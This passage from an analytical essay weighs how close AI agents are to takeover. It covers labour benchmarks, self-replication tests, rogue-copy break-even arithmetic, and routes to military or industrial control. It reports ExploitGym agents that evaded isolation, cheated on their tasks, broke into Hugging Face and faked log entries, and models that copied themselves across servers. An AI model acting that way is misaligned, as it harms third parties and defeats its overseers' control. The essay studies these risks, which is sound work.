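Software comes next. People can use it as soon as it is finished, and a computer can often test it within seconds. This may help explain why AI systems are strong at hacking and AI research, which mostly involve writing and running code. AI research is already somewhat slower, because large experiments tie up expensive chips for days or weeks.

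Biology is even slower, because scientists still have to make and test the proteins that AI helps them design. No AI system is publicly known to have taken a new weapon or a self-copying machine from idea to working product.

An AI system might soon exceed all human mathematicians combined and still lack the technology research superpower, which would require outdoing the rest of the world's laboratories, engineering firms and weapons programs together. Mathematical proofs by AI systems are evidence about only one part of technology research, though many people expected that part to be the hardest.

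### Economic productivity

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance jobs that clients have paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if a client would find its work at least as good.

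When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The increase took less than a year, and newer models would probably do better.

Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a powerful chip. A second agent criticized the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. Even with this help, most of the results were not good enough to sell. For example, when asked to redesign a bathroom and provide realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

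AI agents are also poor judges of this kind of work. The researchers' automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. An agent that worked for itself would likewise send clients bad work without realizing it, and would soon have a bad reputation.

By a rough calculation, such an agent would earn about $22,000 if it attempted all 240 projects and succeeded on 15.8% of them, assuming those jobs were of average value. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, so attempting them all could cost as much as $36,000. The agent would break even at about $92 per project. If it could tell in advance which 38 projects it would do well, it would spend at most $5,700 and make a profit of more than $16,000, so knowing which jobs to turn down would be worth more to it than a moderate improvement in skill.

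Agents' success at a job did not depend much on how long it took people. They took minutes to finish some artwork and programming that would have taken a person hours, but failed at tasks a skilled professional does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recorded song. A system with such uneven skills would still need to hire people.

Brand and Burnham warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that tests like this use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. A real job includes finding out what the client wants, chasing missing information and dealing with changes of plan. Even a score of 100% on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely.

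AI is furthest behind in economic productivity by Bostrom's standard, which requires more than half of the world's economic output. That output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a company whose AI earned $100 billion a year would account for less than 0.1% of it.

### Products and autonomous systems

These results come from different models, so we can't conclude from them that any single AI system is strong at hacking, persuasion and mathematics. The persuasion experiments used six models from four companies, and the forecasting team consisted of ten bots. A single frontier model may well be strong in most of the six abilities, since developers train these models to be general, but nobody has tested one model on all six under the same conditions.

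The results also depend on the expertise and computing power that people supplied. Anthropic's faster progress comes from combining AI with expert researchers and very large data centers, and an escaped model would leave both behind. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their own models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. An escaped copy on a rented server would have the same skills as a copy inside the company, but it could try far fewer ideas and check far fewer of its mistakes.

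Most importantly, the company decides what the system's work is for. Suppose a million copies of a model each do $50 of work a day. The resulting $50 million a day goes to the company and its customers, not to the copies. The copies have no common plan. One may be writing advertisements while another looks for security flaws in a website, and the company can retrain them or switch them off. The abilities would belong to one autonomous system only if the copies pursued a shared goal of their own and could use the company's computers, money or staff to pursue it.

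That could happen gradually. The more research a company hands over to its models, the less its staff can check, and the more chances the models have to influence their successors. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is evidence about control as well as skill. If researchers now get through ten days of work in one, they have about a tenth as much time to check each piece.

Most of the comparison groups were small, as the table below shows. The table's last column applies the civilization-wide standard to all six abilities, although Bostrom requires it for only three.

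| Ability | Best evidence | Comparison group | How far the group falls short of the rest of civilization combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | METR: Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before | Anthropic's own earlier pace | Very far: it leaves out every other AI developer |
| Strategizing | Wilson: the best bots roughly equal professionals | Ten professional forecasters | Very far: ten people, who predict events but don't plan against anyone |
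| Social manipulation | Hackenburg and colleagues: AI systems shift opinions by about 12.9 points, elite debaters by 8.3 | Just under 300 members of the public, debaters and canvassers | Very far: it leaves out politicians, negotiators and people's own friends |
| Hacking | Kovacs: OpenAI's Astra reached the "Critical" level | The defenses of many well-protected systems | Less far: the main omissions are defenders with equally strong AI and systems that are not on a network |
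| Technology research | The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians who had tried to prove it | Far: mathematicians are a tiny share of the world's researchers, and a proof is not a working technology |
| Economic productivity | Center for AI Safety: Claude Fable 5 matched professionals on 15.8% of projects | The freelancers who did the same 240 projects | Very far: their work was worth about $140,000, in a world economy of more than $100 trillion a year |

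## What have AI agents obtained when they started with little?

In a test of hacking or freelance work, someone else supplies and pays for the computers, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could get computers or money for itself. There is less evidence on whether agents can do that. Agents have broken into a real company and taken control of some of its systems, and they have copied models onto computers that researchers had prepared. There is no good public evidence that any agent has paid for its own computing power and then expanded.

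### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest real case happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't offer a way in.

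OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them made contact anyway, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

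One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the rest something. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. The agents had in effect gained helpers, but these were other agents that OpenAI was paying for.

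The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, not to gain power. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in their flags at the start and passed.

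An agent that did want power would have found the same gains useful. The table compares what the agents had at the start with what OpenAI says they obtained.

| Resource | What the agents started with | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | An internal service for installing software | The public internet |
| Computing power | OpenAI's computers, which ran the models throughout | The ability to run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face |
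| Control over other computers | Ordinary permissions | Administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's servers |
| Information | Their tasks and what they had learned in training | Passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories |

The agents went from running code on a single worker to having high-level access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's corrected figures, reported in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half of them.

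Most of the activity ended before anyone intervened. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at once, including every central coordinator's that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not notice a problem until July 19, when agents were taking over parts of its own research network. It began shutting down the tests the next day, and by July 25 it had stopped all use of the model behind most of the attack.

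OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on June 27, when its staff followed up a security alert and found ExploitGym agents using a message board of the same kind. The people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. This is some reason to doubt that a company would notice a takeover attempt in time, especially since the agents were not trying to hide from people. About 7% of the agent records that METR examined contained small faked entries, and in the cases it saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer.

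The agents started with an enormous amount of computing power, but they had to find their own way onto the internet. For a sense of scale, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days just to analyze what the agents had done. The agents stopped working when the runs ended, regardless of how many of Hugging Face's servers they could control. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents with plenty of computing power can gain access to other people's systems, but weak evidence that they could use that access to keep themselves running.

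Later that month, during a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent used fake online identities to press a real programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Can a model copy itself?

To keep running after its developer tries to shut it down, an agent needs a copy of itself on a computer the developer doesn't control. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown, as a distinct type of threat. At the time this was mostly a forecast, because the best models could not complete every step of the process.

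AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the steps separately. An agent has to obtain money and computing power, get a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), install them on a new machine, and keep them running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

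The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete the steps one after another without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but some failures would reveal what it was doing.

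In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together. In each run, an agent had to break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it. The servers were easy targets because each had a single flaw and no additional defenses. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused to take part.

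| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download. To copy themselves, they would first have to steal their weights from Anthropic or OpenAI.

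Breaking into the server was easier than producing a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. The most common reason for failure was that the part of the system that did the copying did not find the model's files. This matches the weakness AISI found in 2025. The jump from 16% to 81% between two versions of Claude suggests the weakness is disappearing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

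A copy could also make further copies. In the most striking run, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

However, the researchers had rented every machine, put a flaw in each target and arranged for each copy to find the next target at a known address. An agent on the open internet would have to search for servers that had both a flaw it could exploit and a chip with about 80 gigabytes of memory. Most web servers have no such chip, and the companies that own these chips have more reason than most to protect them.

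The agents in this experiment also did what the researchers asked. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developer was going to replace them.

Besides copying its files, a model can reproduce by training offspring on its own output, which Hintze (2026) tried in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Small language models can replicate and even evolve, but training offspring this way is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. Stealing its own weights would be a more practical way for a large model to reproduce.

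Since METR's 2024 analysis, models have gone from failing some of the steps to completing all of them against weak targets. Over the same period, the leading companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first listed replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a list of research topics, so it no longer delays a model's release.

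### Agents in business

An agent with an income could rent computers legally, which would be safer than stealing them. The company Andon Labs has tested this by putting agents in charge of real shops and cafés. Hiring people turned out to be fairly easy. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent running a café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. This supports Bostrom's view that a system could find people to do physical work, at least if the work is ordinary and the pay is real.

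Making a profit has been much harder. Andon Labs set up Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, with an agent called Luna as its manager. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reported that the store had lost about $13,000 and needed to make around $500 a day to cover its monthly costs. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that it was still losing money in September.

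Luna also has trouble remembering its own decisions. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written. Such forgetfulness would be more dangerous to a secret plan that takes months than to a shop, because nobody would be there to remind the agent of the plan.

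Luna started with far more than internet access, including a company that could sign a lease and enough money to absorb its early mistakes. A purely online business needs less. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses it lists had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

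New businesses often lose money, and eight small failures don't rule out an occasional big success. Someone who copied a thousand agents would need only a few of them to do well. But the trials are evidence against the idea that a capable agent can easily get rich online.

The trials cover only honest income, because no responsible researcher would let an agent defraud real people to see how much it could make. They may therefore greatly underestimate what an agent willing to steal could obtain. Such an agent would benefit from models being better at hacking than at running shops, but it would make enemies, and banks can freeze stolen money.

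### Where an agent would break even

How much an agent must earn depends on what it costs to run. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two of Nvidia's H100 chips. In 2025 an H100 typically rented for about $2 to $4 an hour. At $2 per chip, one copy of the model would cost $4 an hour, or $96 a day.

The Remote Labor Index is the best measure of what an agent could earn from honest online work. Its projects were worth $583 on average, so Claude Fable 5's 15.8% success rate made each attempt worth about $92, or $3.84 an hour if every attempt took the full 24 hours allowed.

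That is slightly less than the $4 it costs to rent the two chips. But Fable 5 is proprietary, and an agent that had to buy access to it would pay more. If it spent the researchers' limit of $150 on each project, it would have to succeed on 26% of projects to break even.

For an agent that rents its own chips, the success rate it needs is:

success rate = (hours per project × cost per hour) / average payment

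The table applies this to a model that runs on two chips. It includes a range because rents change quickly and some forecasters expect them to rise severalfold.

| Rent per chip per hour | Success rate needed if a project takes 24 hours | Success rate needed if a project takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.2% | 2.1% |
| $2 | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| $5 | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| $10 | 82.3% | 20.6% |

If agents take six hours or less, as they do on some jobs, the best of them may already be good enough to cover the rent, except at the highest price.

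An escaped copy might not do so well. An open model small enough to run on two chips would probably do worse than Fable 5. The projects in the index also come with a client, whereas a real freelancer spends unpaid hours finding work and has to compete for it with people and other companies' agents. If a copy had work only a quarter of the time but paid rent around the clock, it would need four times the success rate in the table.

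Computing costs matter less for a business like Andon Market, whose rent alone is about $250 a day, compared with $96 for the chips. Even free computing wouldn't have made the store profitable if its revenue was far below its expenses.

### When copies would multiply

Breaking even keeps one copy alive. For a population to grow, the average copy has to bring in enough to start more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. Over a short period:

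growth per day = new copies started per copy − share of copies shut down

Suppose a copy of an AI agent earns $120 a day and pays $96 in rent, which leaves $24. If setting up another copy costs $480, including some rent in advance, each copy can pay for a new one every 20 days. The population would then grow by 5% a day and double in about two weeks. If cloud companies closed 5% of the copies' accounts every day, the population would stop growing, and if they closed 8%, it would shrink.

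The same formula applies to copies running on hacked machines. These machines cost no rent, but the owner of an expensive chip is likely to notice that someone else is using it. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts. For the population to grow at that rate, each copy would have to attack at least four suitable servers before being removed. When Qwen3.5-122B attacked the third server in a chain, it succeeded 6% of the time, and at that rate each copy would have to attack at least 17.

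With an 81% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would need only two, but it made copies of Qwen rather than of itself. Those copies would be no better at hacking than Qwen is, so Qwen's lower success rate would determine whether the population grew.

Nobody has published an experiment in which a copy starts with a small sum of money or a network link, has no targets or customers prepared for it, and leaves more than one working successor on average, with the successors doing the same for several generations. This is therefore the result to watch for. A chain of three copies is a step towards it, but when each copy makes one more, each generation has only one copy and the chain ends at the first failure.

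Even steady growth would take a while to produce much computing power. In the example with the rented chips, a population that doubled every two weeks would need almost eight months to go from one copy to 100,000. It would then use 200,000 chips, as many as the fictional Sable has at the start of its story. It would also have to earn $12 million a day, with all 100,000 copies looking for the same kinds of online work.

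## What stands between control of computers and control of armies and industry?

Even if 100,000 AI copies earned enough to pay for their chips, they would own no weapons, power stations or factories. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Even then, people would still guard the data centers and run the power stations, and they could switch both off. To have a decisive strategic advantage, a system would need a way to stop them.

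Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes the recent hacking incidents seriously but doubts that they will lead to AI overthrowing governments by force. Jake Steckler is a former US Army officer. He describes three routes to physical control:

- **Taking over existing weapons.** In the most common version, the armed forces have already handed control of drones and other systems to AI.
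- **Building new weapons.** The system could build its own automated factories, take over existing ones, or persuade enough people to do the manufacturing.
- **Getting armed forces to stand down.** The system could threaten or persuade leaders to order this. It could also control something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that people don't dare to resist.

A system might combine these routes. Whichever routes it used, it would have to seek power, and people would have to be too careless to stop it.

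### Taking over existing weapons

The US armed forces have more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in roughly 80 countries and territories. They have thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. As Steckler points out, people operate and physically secure this equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet.

He was one of hundreds of company commanders and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

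This is good evidence that an AI system could not seize such a unit's weapons. It is weaker evidence that the unit could keep fighting, because helicopters need fuel, spare parts and orders, and much of the supply system runs on networked computers. But cutting off an army's fuel doesn't give the AI control of its helicopters, and a unit with a few days' fuel left could do a lot of damage to data centers, which can't be moved or hidden.

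Although drones look easier to take over, Steckler says that today's AI-enabled ones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI built for one job. People also have to switch on the small ones before a flight and launch the larger ones from catapults. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, emphasizes instead that AI increasingly directs weapons with minimal human oversight. Both descriptions can be true, because a drone can still need a crew when software chooses the targets, though the crew may have little left to decide. Someone who hacked that software could misdirect strikes but would still need the crew to get a drone off the ground.

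Before AI could control the armed forces as a whole, Steckler argues, they would have to replace much of their equipment with technology that is still theoretical. They replace things slowly:

- Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete.
- Until 2019, the network for commanding US nuclear forces still relied on 8-inch floppy disks, which date from the 1970s.
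- In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft, which had entered service in 1975. It was still flying the A-10 decades later.

These examples mostly come from peacetime, and a war can change an army much faster. Ukraine had few small attack drones at the start of 2022 and built more than a million in 2024. But nearly all of them needed a human pilot, so Ukraine's army adopted a new weapon quickly while keeping people in control of it.

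### Would rivalry make armies depend on AI?

Steckler is answering people who expect armies to hand control to AI because their rivals will. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as AI can discover them. She expects every country's armed forces to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's AI-run forces. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, meaning they had goals their developers did not intend, they might cooperate to remove both governments from power.

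The comparison with cars supports using AI more than it supports giving up control of it, since an officer still drives a police car. Cotra's conclusion requires fighting to become too fast for people to follow. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defense analyst Paul Scharre distinguished cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, from physical warfare, which logistics slow down. But a few physical defenses also have to work within seconds. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person to decide. These guns are a precedent for handing over a lethal decision when people are too slow, although each protects only one ship.

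According to Scharre, AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defense budget. This suggests that full dependence on AI is a long way off, but spending is an imperfect measure because software costs far less than ships. An army could spend 1% of its budget on AI and still be unable to organize its supplies without it.

Some military writers want to go further. In *Beyond Belief*, an article for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that moral concerns should not limit the development of AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They think such concerns have rarely stopped anyone from developing terrible weapons, and that rules work better once a weapon has spread. Hill and Gerras don't set policy, but Steckler himself expects national security professionals to dismiss dramatic takeover scenarios, which would give them less reason to avoid depending on AI.

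In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described a "sudden robot coup" that such dependence could lead to. In this scenario, the United States and China each build a vast autonomous robot army to compete with the other, and both are pleased with their progress until the robots seize power. Greenblatt thinks the coup could work even while people believe their human forces are stronger, because the robots could coordinate extremely well and use cyberattacks to disrupt the response.

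Greenblatt points out that a remote off switch, the obvious safeguard, is awkward to design because the AI must not be able to tamper with the switch or shield the robots from its signal. Generals might also dislike the switch, since an enemy who learned the signal could turn off their army during a battle.

Morgan S suggests that a system in charge of a large robot army would have to do little besides disable its off switch. This scenario therefore requires much less ability than most others, but it can't happen until people have built the army.

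Greenblatt told a newer version of the story in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. In it, AI systems already run the robot army and work throughout the economy. One starts a takeover, and the others decide it is a good time to join. Because they haven't planned this together, there may be no conspiracy to discover beforehand.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that AI systems would first cause smaller disasters, doing billions of dollars of damage or killing people, and that society would react. Steckler likewise argues that armies change slowly enough for the world to become more aware of the risks in the meantime. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that if AI systems had to act early, people might catch them and learn from the attempt. But people don't always act on a warning. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff discovered that its agents were using an unauthorized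 message board, and they let the test continue.

The two sides also disagree about how serious a warning the attack on Hugging Face was. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, felt that it was more than 50% of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was considering the agents' motives and what they had managed to do together. Steckler thinks much more of the distance remains, because the agents had done nothing to overcome the physical obstacles.

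The researcher Carl Shulman, who Steckler says has also written such scenarios, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 why he emphasizes cyberattacks. By the time an AI system is using robots to shoot people or has taken control of territory, it has already done many things it was not supposed to do, so it would have to get around the people and software that check its behavior before it could use force. On this view, a takeover would begin with hacking, but success at hacking is weak evidence that the system could complete the takeover.

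### Building new weapons and factories

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, combines military rivalry with a huge industrial build-up. In its darker ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems can build robot factories with little regulation. The two countries' AI systems eventually cooperate. By 2030, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills humanity because people are in the way of its plan to cover the land with factories and solar panels.

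In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) finds this ending highly unrealistic. He accepts that someone could build a superintelligence with the wrong goals. But he objects that such scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. He thinks they treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough system can hack, or like a chess game that the smarter player always wins.

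Kaveh objects that a machine civilization needs an enormous amount of material, which takes a long time to haul around the world, and that even a superintelligence could not duplicate global supply chains overnight. Kaveh adds that it would also have to prepare a coordinated attack on the whole world without anyone noticing.

George Hotz, an engineer whose company sells a device about as complex as a phone, raises similar doubts in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), a response to a different scenario. He describes suppliers sending the wrong part and a chip warping in the oven. Shipping by sea from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten either.

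These examples are mainly about delays, which are different from limits on quantity. A chip factory has thousands of chips in progress at once, so the three months delay the first ones but don't reduce how many the factory can then make each month. A more serious limit is how quickly new factories can start production, because each one needs machines from other factories.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, separates bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks that slow automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. *AI 2027* answers the concern about computing power by arguing that smarter researchers use it more efficiently. Kaveh could accept this and still object, because better algorithms do not speed up the physical steps of construction, such as the setting of concrete.

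The length of the build-up depends mostly on how fast the machines can multiply. Suppose a system starts with 10,000 robots and needs 10 million, which is still fewer than the number of people who work in American factories. The number of robots would then have to double about ten times.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to go from 10,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 7 months |
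| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 8 months | Almost 7 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |

For comparison, American military aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 48,000 in 1942, doubling about every eight months. Growth then slowed. The country had large car factories to convert and a government that put weapons first. If robots multiplied at the same speed, a build-up that began in 2028 would end in late 2034, much too late for *AI 2027* but far sooner than Kaveh's "probably ever" suggests.

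A superintelligence might do much better than the wartime United States. The best available evidence that this is physically possible is Damon Binder's design, cited by Epoch AI, for a solar power system that could double within weeks. But Binder assumes an economy with abundant robot labor, so his design doesn't show where the first few million robots would come from, which is the stage Kaveh doubts.

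Molecular machines like those in the mail-ordered DNA scenario would avoid most of these problems. Several possible replies to Kaveh don't depend on such machines.

A system might not need a new supply chain. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which humanoid robots operate existing machines. The system could then use existing mines, ports and power stations, which would greatly reduce how much material it had to move. The post also says that a country under AI control would be most vulnerable to outside attack while building the robotic infrastructure.

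The system might also build factories openly. In *AI 2027*, governments want the factories, so the system only has to hide its intentions. Greenblatt thinks the most plausible story is that people give AI systems everything they need. In this story, the systems cure diseases and develop industry while secretly sabotaging the research that would reveal their goals. They act only when they have an overwhelming advantage, or when people start to get in the way.

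This answers Kaveh's point about detection well, but it answers the point about time only if the system can safely wait, which would mean giving up the 2030 date. Besides the risk that another AI acts first, Greenblatt gives two reasons why a system might not wait: people might get better at controlling AI, or the system might be impatient.

In another of Greenblatt's scenarios, which needs fewer robots, a system builds an industrial base just large enough to maintain itself and then kills most people with engineered diseases. He thinks AI systems with roughly human-level abilities might manage this if they were fast and very well coordinated. Afterwards they would need robots or surviving human helpers to keep the power on. Greenblatt says he hasn't analyzed how quickly anyone could build enough robots, or how many of the robots people would destroy once they suspected an AI.

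Epoch AI recommends estimating whether a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build a given technology within a few years. This could help here because it doesn't require predicting what a superintelligence would think of. Smarter systems could build anything the expert-level systems could. If the expert-level systems couldn't build the technology, the two sides would at least know which extra abilities they disagreed about. For *AI 2027*, the estimate would be about whether such systems could build a robot industry that can run and expand without people.

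### Getting armed forces to stand down

An AI system that could make armies give up would need far fewer weapons of its own. According to Patel (2023), in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the methods Shulman discussed include threatening mutual destruction with biological weapons and offering technology and other advantages to countries that worked with the system.

Governments sometimes order their troops to stop fighting. In April 1940, the Danish government surrendered within hours of the German invasion, with German bombers over Copenhagen, and most Danish soldiers obeyed. But Germany already had troops in the country to take control. An AI system with no forces of its own would need the people who had surrendered to keep obeying after the shock wore off.

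Threats can also fail even when the attacker carries them out. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) describes the war on Iran as another failure of strategic air power, even with the help of AI. An AI system that could bomb a country or shut down its electricity might likewise fail to make its government give in.

A threat would have to work on every country that could attack the system. Suppose ten countries could do so, and each had a 90% chance of standing down. If they decided independently, all ten would stand down only 35% of the time. In reality they would watch each other, so one surrender might lead to more, or might convince the rest to attack while they still could.

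Offering a deal seems easier, because the system needs only one country to accept. A government losing a war might welcome advanced weapons without asking many questions about the adviser who designed them. In return, the system would get land, factories and soldiers to protect them. This would be a much better starting position than running on a rented server, but the system would still have to defeat or deter the other countries, and its hosts might try to switch it off.

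### Many steps or many routes

Steckler does not claim that any single obstacle is insurmountable. His argument is that a takeover requires many unlikely events, which he calls "compounding unlikelihood". Suppose it takes six steps, each with a 70% chance of success, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The figures here and below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these chances. The chance of completing all six steps is:

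0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 11.8%, or about 12%

Steckler's opponents think that a system would have many ways to succeed. Greenblatt keeps a list of possible routes, and Morgan S argues that the branching points allow exponentially many. If there are three independent routes, each with the same 11.8% chance, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.118)³ = 31%

This calculation also assumes that the three routes are independent. If they are fully correlated, whatever blocks one blocks all three, and the chance stays at 12%.

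The routes probably share some steps but not all. Each requires a system that seeks power, escapes its developers' control and avoids being shut down early. The later steps differ, since robots require factories and threats require leaders who believe them. The table includes a case in which three routes share their first three steps and then have three separate steps each.

| Chance of success at each step | One route, or three fully correlated routes | Three routes that share three steps | Three independent routes |
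|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% | 25% | 31% |
| 90% | 53% | 71% | 90% |

The chance of success at each step matters more here than the number of routes. Increasing that chance from 70% to 90% raises a single route's chance of success from 12% to 53%, a larger gain than a system gets from having three independent routes instead of one.

The disagreement about armies matters most here. Steckler thinks the armed forces are unlikely to hand weapons over to AI, because they would have to change in ways they have resisted for decades. Cotra and Greenblatt expect people to hand them over anyway, to keep up with their rivals. If they are right, one of the hardest steps becomes one of the easiest, because the system doesn't have to bring the handover about.

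The steps may also be linked. A system that has already escaped its developers' control is probably unusually capable, so it has a better chance at the later steps. If the first step has a 70% chance of success, and success raises the chance of each of the other five to 90%, the chance of completing one route is about 41%. Steckler's argument is strongest if different obstacles require different abilities. For example, skill at hiding from a company's monitoring software may not help much with building a chip factory.

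An AI system's chance of taking over the US armed forces also depends on how much time it has. Steckler's evidence that the forces replace equipment slowly is a strong reason to doubt a takeover by 2030. It is a much weaker reason to doubt one by 2050, because the forces will have replaced much of their present equipment by then.

Public estimates are rarely this detailed. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, argues that such percentages express subjective confidence, because there are no past cases to calculate odds from. The same is true of the chances in the table. Two people who agreed on the odds of every step could still arrive at 12% and 31% if the first thought that a single obstacle, such as human control of the power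 supply, would defeat all three routes and the second did not.

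## How far can greater ability make up for fewer resources?

A system's chance of completing each step of a takeover depends on both its abilities and its resources. People who agree on how much of each a system has can still disagree about how far greater ability can make up for fewer resources. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence needs little besides its mind and some way to act on the world. Steckler and Kaveh put far more weight on soldiers, raw materials and factories.

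### A formula for the trade-off

A simple formula makes this disagreement easier to pin down. Let A be how able a system is compared with everyone else, and R how much it controls compared with everyone else combined. Then:

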